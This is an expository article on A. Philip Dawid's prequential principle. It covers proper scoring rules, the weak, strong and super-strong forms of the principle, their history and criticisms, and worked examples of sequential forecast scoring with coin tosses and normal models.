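# Dawid's prequential principle: judging forecasters by their one-step-ahead predictions

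## Forecasts, scores and where the idea came from

The prequential approach judges statistical models, and any other source of forecasts, by the predictions they make one at a time, each before its outcome is known. The British statistician A. Philip Dawid introduced it in 1984 and formed the name from "predictive" and "sequential". In most statistical work, the analyst collects all the observations, fits a model to them as a batch and checks how good the fit is. Dawid proposed going through the data in order instead.

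Dawid describes the procedure in a set of lecture slides, *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*. After seeing the first *i* observations, the forecaster predicts observation *i* + 1, then sees that observation and predicts the next. When the data run out, the analyst compares the sequence of forecasts with the sequence of outcomes. Weather and price data already have a time order; for other data, the analyst can impose one. A forecasting system is anything that issues the forecasts, including a fitted equation, a person or a program whose workings nobody understands.

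You need a scoring rule to turn the comparison at the end into a number, and some familiarity with likelihood to understand what Dawid was reacting against.

### Probability forecasts and proper scoring rules

A probability forecast is a probability distribution over the possible outcomes. For an event that either happens or doesn't, one number specifies the distribution, such as a 30 percent chance of rain in Denver today. Dawid uses this as his running example in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), where he notes that American forecasters routinely made such statements. They had also experimented with interval forecasts, such as a 75 percent probability that the day's maximum temperature would fall between 63 and 67 °F.

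A single day cannot show whether a forecast of a 30 percent chance of rain was right, but the forecast can still be scored. A scoring rule is a function that assigns a loss to a forecast based on the outcome. Some natural-looking rules are bad because they reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. Suppose the loss is |*p* − *y*|, where *p* is the forecast probability of rain and *y* is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.3 expects a loss of 0.3(1 − *p*) + 0.7*p*, which equals 0.3 + 0.4*p*. This is smallest at *p* = 0, so the forecaster does best by announcing that rain is impossible, despite believing it has a 30 percent chance.

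Glenn Brier, writing for meteorologists in 1950, was the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play" in this way, according to the history in Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. His answer was to square the distance:

$$S_{\text{Brier}}(p, y) = (p - y)^2.$$

A forecast of 0.3 now loses 0.49 if it rains and 0.09 if it stays dry. If a forecaster believes the probability of rain is 0.3, the expected loss from announcing *p* is 0.21 + (*p* − 0.3)². The honest forecast of 0.3 therefore has the smallest expected loss, 0.21. Announcing 0.5, for example, raises it to 0.25.

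John McCarthy, later famous for the programming language Lisp, stated the general condition in 1956. Let *S*(*P*, *Q*) be the expected loss of announcing the distribution *P* when the outcome follows *Q*. The rule is proper if

$$S(Q, Q) \le S(P, Q) \quad \text{for all } P \text{ and } Q,$$

and strictly proper if equality holds only when *P* = *Q*. The Brier score is strictly proper. So is log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened:

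$$S_{\log}(P, y) = -\ln p(y).$$

The logarithmic score is measured in nats. A forecast of 0.3 loses −ln 0.3 = 1.20 nats if it rains and −ln 0.7 = 0.36 nats if it doesn't. If the forecaster believes the probability of rain is 0.3, the expected loss is 0.61 nats for announcing 0.3 and 0.69 nats for announcing 0.5. For a quantity on a continuous scale, such as temperature, *p*(*y*) is a probability density, which can exceed 1, so the loss can be negative. The continuous ranked probability score extends the Brier score to such quantities by adding up (integrating) the Brier scores for the events "the outcome is at most *x*" over all thresholds *x*.

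Under both rules, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe, but the rules penalize mistakes differently, especially when the forecast is near zero. If an event happens after a forecast of 0.01, the Brier score is 0.98 and the log loss is 4.6 nats. With a forecast of 0.001, the Brier score rises only to 0.998, while the log loss rises to 6.9. A forecast of exactly zero gets a Brier score of 1 and an infinite log loss.

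This can reverse a ranking. Suppose an event happens on one day in a hundred, forecaster A always gives it a probability of 0.0001, and forecaster B always gives it 0.05. In the long run, A has the better average Brier score (0.0100 against 0.0115), but B has the better average log loss (0.081 nats against 0.092). Properness guarantees only that no forecaster beats the true distribution in expectation. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinitely many observations. They see this as unavoidable, so whoever runs the comparison has to pick the rule that suits the use of the forecasts.

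Of the two big public forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses log loss. Meteorologists often report both, as *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026) does. That paper also compares Brier scores with those of climatology, a simple benchmark that always forecasts the event's long-run frequency. If the frequency is *p*, the benchmark scores *p*(1 − *p*), so in a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, a forecaster has to score below 0.21 to show any skill.

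Some authors flip the sign so that higher scores are better. Here lower is always better.

### Likelihood, and why a fitted model looks too good

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions, one for each value of an unknown parameter θ. A simple example is a coin that lands heads with probability θ, independently on each toss. Suppose ten tosses give seven heads in a particular order. The likelihood of a value of θ is the probability that value gives the observed data, here θ⁷(1 − θ)³. Maximum likelihood estimation picks the θ with the largest likelihood, which for these tosses is 0.7, the observed share of heads.

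Suppose the coin is fair. The true value, θ = 0.5, gives these ten tosses a probability of 1/1024, or about 0.00098, while the fitted value gives them about 0.0022. The fitted value therefore makes the tosses about 2.3 times as probable as the true value does, even though the true value generated them. Whatever the data, the maximum of the likelihood can never be smaller than its value at the true θ, and in this example the two are equal only if exactly five heads come up.

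The loss, minus the logarithm of the likelihood, is 6.1 nats for the fitted coin on the old tosses and 6.9 for the fair coin. On ten new tosses the fair coin loses 6.9 nats again, but the fitted coin loses 7.8 on average. The typical distortion over repeated data sets is a bit milder. In well-behaved models that contain the truth, and with plenty of data, fitting a parameter instead of using its true value lowers the loss by about half a nat on average on the data used for fitting, and raises it by about half a nat on a fresh set of the same size. This difference is negligible for one parameter but adds up to a large one over several hundred.

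When a model is judged on the same data used to fit it, each observation has helped to make its own forecast. In *Prequential Analysis*, the abstract of a tutorial, Dawid calls the resulting over-optimism "substitution bias". Forecasting each observation only from earlier ones removes this bias. So does cross-validation, in which the analyst holds back part of the data, fits the model to the rest, predicts the part held back, and repeats this for each part. But Dawid finds an indirect bias in cross-validation, because observation 3 can help to forecast observation 8 while observation 8 helps to forecast observation 3. In sequential forecasting, only earlier observations help to forecast later ones. Dawid claims that this makes sequential assessment more reliable, even for data with no natural order.

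Bayesian statistics has another way of handling the unknown θ. Before seeing data, the analyst writes down a prior, a probability distribution over the values θ might take. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the product to a total of one, and the result is the posterior, the distribution over θ after the data. The rescaling constant matters in its own right. It is the marginal likelihood, the probability of all the data after averaging over the prior:

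$$m(x) = \int p(x \mid \theta)\,\pi(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

With a prior that spreads θ evenly between 0 and 1, the marginal likelihood of the seven heads and three tails is 1/1320, slightly below the fair coin's 1/1024. The fitted coin's likelihood was more than twice the fair coin's. That advantage disappears here because no value of θ was fitted to the tosses before scoring.

The same prior gives a forecast for each toss. After *r* heads in *n* tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2), a case Dawid worked through in 1982. This probability starts at 1/2 and rises to 2/3 if the first toss is heads. After that one head, maximum likelihood would put the probability of heads at 1, so a tail on the second toss would give an infinite log loss.

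### From hospital tests to the 1984 paper

Dawid traces the idea to medicine in *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (Vovk and Shafer, 2023). Probably from the early 1970s, a group of senior clinicians and some statisticians from University College London, including Dawid, met twice a year at the Royal College of Physicians. The group, which the physician Wilfrid Card had helped set up, discussed how to make the best use of limited resources for testing patients, which the doctors called "test reduction". At some point the group came to discuss probabilistic predictions, and Dawid began to wonder what they meant and when they were relevant to what a doctor wants to know.

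*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* came out of those discussions. Earlier theoretical work on the quality of probability judgements had mostly concerned unrelated quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower and the freezing point of mercury. Dawid thought this was a poor description of weather forecasting, in which the forecaster predicts tomorrow's weather, sees what happens, and uses that knowledge to predict the day after. This loop of forecast and feedback became the paper's subject.

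Its main theorem concerns coherent forecasters, whose probabilities obey the laws of probability theory and so never commit them to a bet that is certain to lose. Such forecasters must be certain that they are well calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities will match the observed frequencies in the long run. Dawid found this alarming, because real forecasters are often poorly calibrated and no sensible one is certain of being well calibrated. He proposed that forecasters treat their own probabilities as tentatively as a hospital treats a computer system for diagnosis, using it while it seems to work and repairing or scrapping it when its predictions clash with the facts. He admitted that this violates coherence.

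Coherence alone is a weak requirement. Joseph Kadane, who accepted the theorem but disputed Dawid's interpretation of it, gave an example in a comment printed with Dawid's paper. Someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent, and we can only see what is wrong with those beliefs by comparing them with the actual weather.

Dawid was ready for this line of thought. In his early years at University College, his head of department, Dennis Lindley, had invited the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti to give a series of lectures. De Finetti held that probability describes a person's view of the world, not a feature of the world itself. In *Bruno de Finetti's Objectivity*, Dawid (2018) summarised the position as holding that probabilities attach only to things one can observe, and that the main aim of statistical inference should be to predict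 what one hasn't observed yet. Lindley said that statisticians should attend to the Roman letters, the *x*s and *y*s, and leave the Greek ones alone. Dawid asked Vovk and Shafer what the point is of an inference about an unknown mean if nobody will ever find out whether it was right.

Dawid went further than many who favor prediction by saying that he does not believe in a "data generating process" at all. "I think there's just data," he said. If no true model exists, there is no point in asking whether a model is true, and we can only compare its forecasts with the outcomes. People who believe in true models can make the same comparison, so the method does not depend on Dawid's view.

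Dawid credits the meteorological literature, particularly Allan Murphy's work with Robert Winkler, with developing proper scoring rules and methods for checking forecasts in sequence. Meteorologists had already been answering the question the doctors raised for decades. Dawid thinks he probably followed up this literature only after writing the 1982 paper. That can be only partly right, since the paper already cites Murphy and Winkler on how well experienced forecasters do, but it is plausible that he learned most of what he took from meteorology afterward.

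Other statisticians were developing similar ideas. Seymour Geisser had called parameters "artificial constructs" in 1975 and ranked predicting observable quantities well above estimating parameters, as *Martingale posterior distributions* (2021) recounts. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* lists Hjorth's "forward validation" of 1982 and work by Jorma Rissanen published in 1984 as close relatives of Dawid's method. Dawid said that the Bayesian predictive school emphasized prediction, whereas he thought "that was all you should be doing".

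Dawid (1984) set out the programme in *Present Position and Potential Developments*, subtitled "The Prequential Approach". It appeared in the Royal Statistical Society's 150th anniversary issue, in a series of personal views on the state of each branch of statistics, and covered statistical theory. He argued that forecasting is the main task of statistics and that statisticians should do it by producing a sequence of one-step-ahead predictive distributions. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025) describes this as a shift from committing to one joint distribution for everything to treating the sequence of forecasts, judged by how they perform, as the primary object of analysis.

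The paper drew little interest at first. Dawid recalls that "nobody else cared", and Glenn Shafer remembers recommending it to colleagues and hearing that it could hardly be fundamental when most of statistics looks at observations in batches. Some four decades later, Dawid replied that working in batches is itself the limitation, because it treats data as "a bag of exchangeable goodies" whose order carries no information. He said that 97 percent of statistics and machine learning still does this, though the figure was surely a rough guess. He also criticized the prequential principle itself, calling it "rather vague" and noting that it comes in a weak and a strong form. He doubted that it had changed what anybody does, apart from his two interviewers and perhaps a few others.

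## What the principle requires

Dawid and Vovk (1999) gave the weak and strong forms their standard statement in *Prequential probability*, and added a super-strong form for forecasters who know more than the record of past outcomes.

All three forms of the principle involve two players, Forecaster and Nature. Forecaster issues one-step-ahead forecasts, and Nature, who stands for whatever determines the outcomes, reveals what happens. The principles restrict the ways anyone may afterward judge how well the forecasts agreed with the outcomes.

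### The weak principle

The weak prequential principle requires any criterion of agreement between forecasts and outcomes to be a function only of the forecasts issued (*f*₁, *f*₂, …) and the outcomes observed (*x*₁, *x*₂, …). Forecaster's method makes no difference, and Forecaster need not have one.

A forecasting method specifies far more probabilities than the forecaster's record contains. Suppose a forecaster has a rule that gives the probability of rain after every possible history of wet and dry days. Over ten days the rule needs 1,023 probabilities: one for the first day, two for the second (one after rain and one after a dry day), four for the third, and so on. Together they determine a joint distribution, which gives the probability of every possible sequence of ten days. The forecaster issues only ten of the 1,023 probabilities, one each day.

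Dawid and Vovk give an example of a criterion that breaks the principle. From a joint distribution one can work out the marginal probability of rain on day *i*, written π*ᵢ*, which is the forecaster's probability for that day before any data come in. It usually differs from the forecast *pᵢ* that the forecaster issues on the day, after seeing the earlier weather. Someone might ask the marginal probabilities to match the frequency of rain in the long run:

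$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \pi_i) \to 0.$$

Nobody can check a forecaster's marginal probabilities from the record of forecasts and outcomes, because two joint distributions can produce the same forecasts on the data that occurred but different marginal probabilities.

The rule (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2) for a coin of unknown bias is a simple case. If every toss lands heads, the rule gives the forecasts 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. Its marginal probability of heads is 1/2 for every toss, since heads and tails are symmetric before the data arrive. A rival forecaster could treat the tosses as independent and decide in advance that their chances of heads are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. The rival's forecasts would be the same as the rule's, but its marginal probabilities would rise toward 1. The rival would pass the criterion above, while the rule would fail because its average gap stays at 1/2. Anyone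 relying on either forecaster would have received the same advice at every toss, so it would be odd to judge them differently.

Replacing π*ᵢ* with the issued forecast *pᵢ* fixes the criterion and gives the simplest form of calibration. Both forecasters now have an average gap of 0.20 after ten heads and less than 0.01 after a thousand, and both pass.

### The strong principle

The weak principle can't be enough by itself. Dawid and Vovk point out that even a criterion that passes every forecaster, or fails every forecaster, satisfies it. *Anytime valid and asymptotically optimal inference driven by predictive recursion* (2023) proposes a test based on the ratio of two forecasting systems, but concedes that agreement with the principle does not justify using the test.

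A useful criterion also needs some assurance that a good forecaster would pass. Suppose Nature draws the outcomes from a joint distribution *P* and Forecaster computes the forecasts from the same *P*. Nobody could do better with the same information, so this forecaster ought to pass. But the calculation that shows this seems to need *P*, and the record doesn't reveal *P*. The strong prequential principle requires the result to hold whatever *P* is. Calibration meets this requirement:

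$$P\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(X_i - p_i) \to 0\right) = 1 \quad \text{for every } P,$$

where *pᵢ* is the probability that *P* gives to *Xᵢ* = 1 after the earlier outcomes. The marginal criterion fails here as well. If *P* describes a coin whose bias is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, every marginal probability is 1/2, but the frequency of heads settles at the coin's actual bias. That is almost never exactly 1/2, so even a forecaster using the true distribution would fail.

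When a criterion comes with a significance level instead of a certainty, the strong principle requires that the level not depend on *P*, at least approximately when there are many observations. *Verification of internal risk measure estimates* (2014) applies the principles to financial risk and uses a more modest version, which requires the criterion to work for every distribution in a specified class.

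Dawid and Vovk also explain the strong principle through collusion. Suppose Nature generates each outcome using the probability Forecaster has just announced. If Forecaster announces a 30 percent chance of rain, it rains with probability 0.3. The forecasts are then correct by construction, however Forecaster chooses them. A criterion obeys the strong principle if its probabilistic justification holds under this collusion for every strategy Forecaster might use.

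### Two forecasters with one record

Many ordinary significance tests violate the strong principle. In such a test, one chooses a statistic and computes the probability, assuming the forecaster's distribution is correct, of a value at least as large as the one observed. A small probability counts against the forecaster. Dawid and Vovk apply such a test to two forecasters.

The autoregressive forecaster expects each value to be about half the one before:

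$$X_1 \sim N(0, \tfrac{4}{3}), \qquad X_i \sim N(\tfrac{1}{2}X_{i-1},\, 1) \quad (i > 1),$$

where *N*(*m*, *v*) is the normal distribution with mean *m* and variance *v*. The starting variance of 4/3 keeps the variance constant, because a quarter of 4/3 plus 1 is 4/3 again. The independent forecaster thinks that earlier values carry no information:

$$X_1 \sim N(0, \tfrac{4}{3}), \qquad X_i \sim N(2, 1) \quad (i > 1).$$

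Now suppose every observation is 4. Half of 4 is 2, so from the second value on the autoregressive forecaster always predicts *N*(2, 1), and so does the independent one. They also agree on the first value, which makes their records identical. A test on the last value, *Xₙ*, nevertheless separates them:

| | Autoregressive forecaster | Independent forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast issued for the last value | *N*(2, 1) | *N*(2, 1) |
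| Distribution of the last value before any data | *N*(0, 4/3) | *N*(2, 1) |
| Distance of 4 above that mean | 3.46 standard deviations | 2 standard deviations |
| Significance level | 0.00027 | 0.023 |

The evidence against the autoregressive forecaster looks far stronger, although both forecasters gave the same one-step-ahead forecast every time, because the test compares the last value with what each would have predicted at the start. The autoregressive forecaster had long since replaced that prediction after a run of 4s. If we test the last forecast error instead, its observed value is 2 and its forecast variance is 1, so the significance level is 0.023 for both forecasters.

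The sum of all *n* values is a better statistic than the last value. At the start, the autoregressive forecaster expects a sum of 0 with a variance of about 4*n*, while the independent forecaster expects about 2*n* with a variance of about *n*. The observed sum of 4*n* is about 2√*n* standard deviations too high for both. The exact figures are 6.79 and 6.84 with ten observations, and 20.13 and 20.17 with a hundred.

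This happens because the sum is closely tied to the total forecast error. Let *mᵢ* be the mean of the forecast for observation *i*. For the autoregressive forecaster, *mᵢ* is half the preceding value, which gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - m_i) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i + \frac{1}{2}x_n.$$

The total error is half the sum plus a leftover term that matters less as *n* grows. For the independent forecaster, the total error is the sum minus the constant 2(*n* − 1). Rescaling a statistic or shifting it by a constant doesn't change how many standard deviations it lies from its mean, so for large *n* a test on the sum is nearly equivalent to a test on the total error. The total error depends only on the forecasts and outcomes, and here it is 2*n* + 2 for both forecasters.

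Dawid and Vovk state the general result for outcomes in a bounded range. If the sum of the forecast variances eventually reaches a large threshold fixed in advance, then the sum of the forecast errors up to that point, divided by the square root of the threshold, is approximately standard normal, whatever distribution the two players share.

Restricting a criterion to forecasts and outcomes does not guarantee this good behaviour. Dawid and Vovk include a counterexample from a 1982 paper by Hill, retold here with a fair coin. Score heads as 1 and tails as 0, and let each day's outcome be today's score minus yesterday's. The running total of these outcomes always stays between −1 and 1, because all the scores except the first and last cancel. A perfect forecaster gives equal chances to 0 and 1 after tails, and to 0 and −1 after heads.

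Suppose a judge treats these forecasts as if they concerned independent quantities. The running total should then wander further and further out, roughly in proportion to √*n*. It doesn't, so the judge rejects a perfect forecaster. The judge has obeyed the weak principle by using only forecasts and outcomes, but the criterion violates the strong one. Using the total forecast error would have avoided this mistake, because each error equals today's score minus 1/2, and the sum of these errors does wander as it should.

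### Forecasters who know more than the record

So far the players have known only past forecasts and outcomes, but real forecasters know much more. *The diachronic Bayesian* (Vovk, 2024) gives the example of the UK Met Office, which receives data from weather stations around the globe and from space. Nobody could write down a joint distribution over all the data that might arrive.

The super-strong principle covers this situation. ℱ*ᵢ*₋₁ denotes all the information available before outcome *i*, including anything outside the official record. Forecaster issues the distribution of *Xᵢ* given ℱ*ᵢ*₋₁, and Nature draws *Xᵢ* from that same distribution. The justification of a criterion must hold for every joint distribution over the outcomes and this extra information. The extra information can include a private coin toss, so the principle also covers forecasters who randomize their forecasts.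 Dawid and Vovk found that the usual criteria, including calibration, meet this stronger requirement with essentially the same proofs.

Outside information also makes it hard to show that a forecaster is inconsistent. Vovk considers a forecaster who, at each of a finite number of steps, announces probabilities for the whole remaining future and never gives any possibility a probability of zero. He proves that any sequence of such forecasts, together with any sequence of outcomes, could have come from a coherent forecaster with suitable extra information. An abrupt change in the forecasts is therefore not enough to show inconsistency, because the forecaster may have learned something new.

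### The likelihood principle

Statisticians already had the likelihood principle for setting aside things that didn't happen. It holds that, given a model, all the information in the data about the model's parameter is in the likelihood function, and constant factors don't matter. *The likelihood principle does not entail a `sure thing', `evil demon'* (2015) illustrates it with a table of the chances of rain and no rain for each day of the week. Someone who observes rain and wants to infer which day it is needs only the row for rain.

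The likelihood principle conflicts with significance tests, because a significance level depends on what the experimenter would have done with other data. If the seven heads and three tails in the earlier example ended with a tail, the experimenter may have planned either to toss ten times or to stop at the third tail. The likelihood is proportional to θ⁷(1 − θ)³ under both plans, so the principle requires the same inference about θ. But for a fair coin, the probability of at least seven heads is 0.17 under the first plan and 0.09 under the second.

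The prequential principle has a similar motivation, and the two have a mathematical link. The rules of probability split the likelihood of a fully specified distribution into one-step forecasts:

$$p(x_1, \ldots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1}).$$

A forecaster's likelihood is the product of the densities that its issued forecasts gave to the actual outcomes, so comparing two such forecasters by their likelihoods obeys the weak prequential principle. When every observation is 4, the autoregressive and independent forecasters have the same likelihood, so this comparison cannot separate them. *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* (2023) describes the common ground as depending only on the observed data.

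The prequential principle still differs from the likelihood principle, which presupposes a model with a parameter and concerns the relative support for its values. The prequential principle needs no model, and it allows a single forecaster to be judged without a rival. It also lets the judge use each issued forecast in full, including the probabilities of outcomes that didn't occur. The continuous ranked probability score does this, and so does any test that uses the forecast's variance. *Anytime valid and asymptotically optimal inference driven by predictive recursion* paraphrases Dawid as excluding hypothetical outcomes from the assessment, which is slightly too broad. The weak principle excludes only the forecasts that Forecaster would have issued after other histories.

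In *Fisherian Inference in Likelihood and Prequential Frames of Reference*, Dawid (1991) argued that inferences respecting either the likelihood principle or the prequential principle will typically be justified in sampling theory when there are enough data. This means that they behave properly over hypothetical repetitions of the experiment. If he is right, a statistician who cares about long-run error rates gives up little by adopting either principle. His claim holds for the sum statistic above, but Hill's example is an exception.

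### Why ignore the forecaster's workings?

Dawid took from Fisher a distinction between the process that produced the data and the model suited to analysing them. In conversation with Vovk and Shafer, he recalled a table of counts that Fisher analysed as if the sample size had been fixed in advance, although the experimenters had used a stopping rule. In prequential analysis, some complicated process may generate both forecasts and outcomes, but the analyst needs only the forecasts it produced.

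Medical statisticians worked this way before Dawid named the principle. His example is the log-rank test, which compares survival in two groups of patients. At each death, the statistician counts the patients still at risk in each group and notes which group the death came from. If the treatment makes no difference, the chance that the death is in the treated group equals that group's share of the patients at risk. These counts depend on who died earlier, yet the test combines them as if they were independent. The statistician doesn't have to model how many patients would have been at risk if the earlier deaths had gone differently.

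*Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (Shafer, 2023) describes a research team that designs an experiment, assigns probabilities to its result, and thinks up the next experiment only after seeing that result. With a different first result, the team might have had different ideas and run a different second experiment. A conventional test of the whole programme would seem to need probabilities for all these possibilities, but often no model could supply them. Shafer writes that Dawid "bravely argued" that these might-have-beens should not matter.

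Also, some forecasters have no rule to inspect. A weather forecaster who arrives at 30 percent after looking at the charts may have no idea what number different charts would have prompted. *Verification of internal risk measure estimates* reproduces Dawid's example of a Chicago forecaster who issued 2,820 twelve-hour forecasts between 1972 and 1976. The forecasts were well calibrated, and one can see this without knowing how the forecaster made them.

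### What the principle leaves out

One objection is that knowing how a forecasting system works can be useful. Suppose the run of 4s ends with a 0. The autoregressive forecaster will predict *N*(0, 1) for the next value, while the independent forecaster will still predict *N*(2, 1). Anyone who had read the two rules would have known this in advance. An engineer who reads the code of a flood model may find an error that affects only extreme rainfall, and years of good forecasts in ordinary weather would not have exposed it.

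The principle seems to cover verdicts on how well past forecasts agreed with outcomes, not every decision about whom to trust next. On the run of 4s, neither forecaster got anything right that the other got wrong, so any reason to prefer one of them for tomorrow comes from outside the record. A good record therefore supports a narrower conclusion than one might like, because it tests a system only on the histories that occurred. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* notes that good calibration has a related limit, since it doesn't imply that the forecasts come from any coherent joint distribution. One fact we still need about how the forecasts were made is that the forecaster had not already seen the outcome.

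The other complaint is that the principle is too vague, and Dawid shares it. He told Vovk and Shafer that he was as confused about the principle as when he introduced it, and that it was more of a "meta-principle". He was probably too hard on the weak form, since anyone can check whether a given criterion uses anything other than forecasts and outcomes. But neither form determines which of the many acceptable criteria to use, and an asymptotic guarantee doesn't establish how many observations are enough. His doubts about the principle's influence on practice seem fair, since even his own example, the log-rank test, is older than the principle.

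Shafer found Dawid's argument appealing but reports that others found it confusing and asked, "What are we really testing?" Vovk (2009), in a later paper also called *Prequential probability*, answers that rejecting a sequence of forecasts means rejecting every forecasting system that could have issued it. The hypothesis being tested is therefore definite, though very broad. This breadth is probably a disadvantage, because a test that must be valid for all these systems cannot exploit the peculiarities of one.

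Dawid and Vovk's own remedy replaces the shared distribution with a game in which a sceptic bets against each forecast at the odds it implies, and large winnings discredit the forecaster. The winnings depend on the forecasts, the bets and the outcomes, and the game has no joint distribution to consult, so nobody can violate the principle. Dawid told Vovk and Shafer that in this setting "the prequential principle isn't a principle, because you can't avoid it", and he called the alternatives that come with a statistical model "excess baggage". For yes-or-no outcomes, Vovk proved that the betting approach and the approach based on all possible forecasting systems assign the same probability to practically any event one might use as a test. Shafer tried to state a prequential testing rule without mentioning bets, and judged the result "overly complex, ill-motivated, and impossible to teach without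 reference to betting".

The game also weakens the objection about useful knowledge. Shafer places no limit on what the sceptic may know, so a sceptic who has read the forecaster's code can use that knowledge to decide when and how much to bet. The engineer who found the error in the flood model can bet heavily against its forecasts when extreme rain approaches. But the engineer cannot discredit the model this way until the extreme rain arrives, and anyone deciding whether to build on the flood plain would want to know about the error sooner.

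## Turning a model into a forecaster and adding up its losses

Unlike a fully specified joint distribution, a statistical model with an unknown parameter doesn't contain a forecast for every possible history. "The coin lands heads with probability θ" gives no numerical probability of heads until the analyst chooses a rule for handling θ, and that probability keeps changing as new data arrive. With such a rule, the analyst can use the model to forecast as a weather forecaster does, observing each outcome before forecasting the next.

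### The loop

The analyst starts with a cumulative score of zero and then works through the data:

1. Issue a probability distribution for the next observation, using only the observations so far.
2. Observe the outcome.
3. Apply the scoring rule and add the loss to the running total.
4. Add the outcome to the data and update the forecaster.
5. Go back to step 1.

Scoring has to come before updating. A program that swaps steps 3 and 4 uses each outcome to improve the forecast of that same outcome, so the total loss comes out too low. Some leaks of future data are harder to spot. For example, if an analyst subtracts the average of the whole series from every observation before starting, the early forecasts use information about later outcomes.

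Writing *Pᵢ* for the forecast of observation *i*, the cumulative score after *n* observations is

$$S^n = \sum_{i=1}^{n} S(P_i, x_i).$$

Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules*, define this sum for any proper scoring rule and let the rule change between steps. The sum is a proper scoring rule for the whole sequence because the honest forecast minimises the expected loss at each step, whatever has happened before, so honest forecasts throughout minimise the expected total.

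### Two ways to handle an unknown parameter

A plug-in forecaster estimates θ from the data so far, often by maximum likelihood, and predicts as if the estimate were the true value. If $x_{1:i}$ stands for the first *i* observations and $\hat\theta_i$ for the estimate based on them, its forecast density is

$$p_{\text{plug-in}}(x_{i+1} \mid x_{1:i}) = p(x_{i+1} \mid x_{1:i}, \hat\theta_i).$$

Dawid notes in his slides that the forecaster has to re-estimate θ after every observation. This is trivial for a coin but takes a lot of computation for a large model, so people who score neural networks often update them only after each block of observations.

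A Bayesian forecaster never settles on one value. It starts from a prior π(θ), computes the posterior πᵢ(θ) after *i* observations, and averages the forecasts of all the θs with the posterior as weights:

$$p_{\text{Bayes}}(x_{i+1} \mid x_{1:i}) = \int p(x_{i+1} \mid x_{1:i}, \theta)\,\pi_i(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

These weights have a sequential meaning of their own. Treat each value of θ as a separate forecaster, and let *Lᵢ*(θ) be its cumulative log loss so far. Then

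$$\pi_i(\theta) \propto \pi(\theta)\,e^{-L_i(\theta)}.$$

If a coin shows heads, heads, tails, a forecaster who always gives heads a probability of 3/4 loses 1.96 nats, and one who always gives it 1/4 loses 3.06. If they started with equal weights, the first now has three times the weight of the second. *Prequential posteriors* (2025) generalises this weighting by allowing other losses and multiplying the total loss by a factor γ, which controls how much the data count relative to the prior. With log loss and γ = 1, the result is the ordinary posterior.

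Plug-in and Bayesian forecasts differ when data are scarce but usually become more similar as data accumulate. For example, if observations come from a normal distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean, then after *i* observations with average *x̄*, the maximum-likelihood plug-in forecast is *N*(*x̄*, 1). A Bayesian with a flat prior forecasts *N*(*x̄*, 1 + 1/*i*), which is wider because *x̄* may differ from the true mean.

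The Bayesian's wider forecast is better on average whatever the true mean is, a known result that *Adaptive Sequential Change Detection using Mixtures of Predictive Distributions* (2026) uses to motivate averaging over parameters. After *i* observations, the plug-in forecast loses on average 1/(2*i*) nats more on the next observation than a forecast made with the true mean, and the Bayesian forecast loses ½ ln(1 + 1/*i*) more. These extra losses are 0.50 and 0.35 after one observation, and 0.050 and 0.048 after ten. Summed from the second observation onward, the Bayesian forecast's expected advantage stays below 0.29 nats however long the run. So in this model the choice between them hardly matters unless there are few data or the comparison is very close.

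A general argument also supports averaging. *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* includes a short proof that, if θ is distributed according to the posterior, no other forecast has a smaller expected log loss. That condition depends on the prior and on the model being adequate.

### Eight tosses

Suppose a coin gives the sequence 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, where 1 means heads. One forecaster always gives heads a probability of 1/2. Another uses the earlier Bernoulli model, where the probability of heads is an unknown θ, and puts a uniform prior on θ. This gives Laplace's rule, which we met in Dawid's 1982 paper and which sets the probability of heads on the next toss to (heads so far + 1)/(tosses so far + 2).

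The table also includes the raw maximum-likelihood plug-in, which forecasts the share of ones so far.

| Toss | Outcome | Raw plug-in: probability of a 1 | Laplace's rule: probability of a 1 | Laplace's rule: loss | Laplace's rule: total | Fixed 1/2: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | undefined | 1/2 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.405 | 1.099 | 1.386 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 3/4 | 1.386 | 2.485 | 2.079 |
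| 4 | 1 | 2/3 | 3/5 | 0.511 | 2.996 | 2.773 |
| 5 | 1 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 0.405 | 3.401 | 3.466 |
| 6 | 1 | 4/5 | 5/7 | 0.336 | 3.738 | 4.159 |
| 7 | 0 | 5/6 | 3/4 | 1.386 | 5.124 | 4.852 |
| 8 | 1 | 5/7 | 2/3 | 0.405 | 5.529 | 5.545 |

Laplace's rule leads after two tosses, falls behind at the first 0, recovers at toss 5, falls behind again at the second 0, and finishes 0.016 nats ahead, which is practically a tie. That seems about right, because a fair coin produces a split at least as uneven as six to two in 29 percent of runs of eight tosses.

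The raw plug-in's loss becomes infinite at toss 3, because it had given the first 0 a probability of zero. The same would happen in any order, since a sequence that contains both outcomes must have a first toss that differs from all the earlier ones. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) had this problem when comparing language models with simple predictors, and set a minimum for all the predictors' probabilities. Here, with a minimum of 0.01 and a first forecast of 1/2, the raw plug-in loses 8.35 nats in total, much more than the forecaster who never learns anything.

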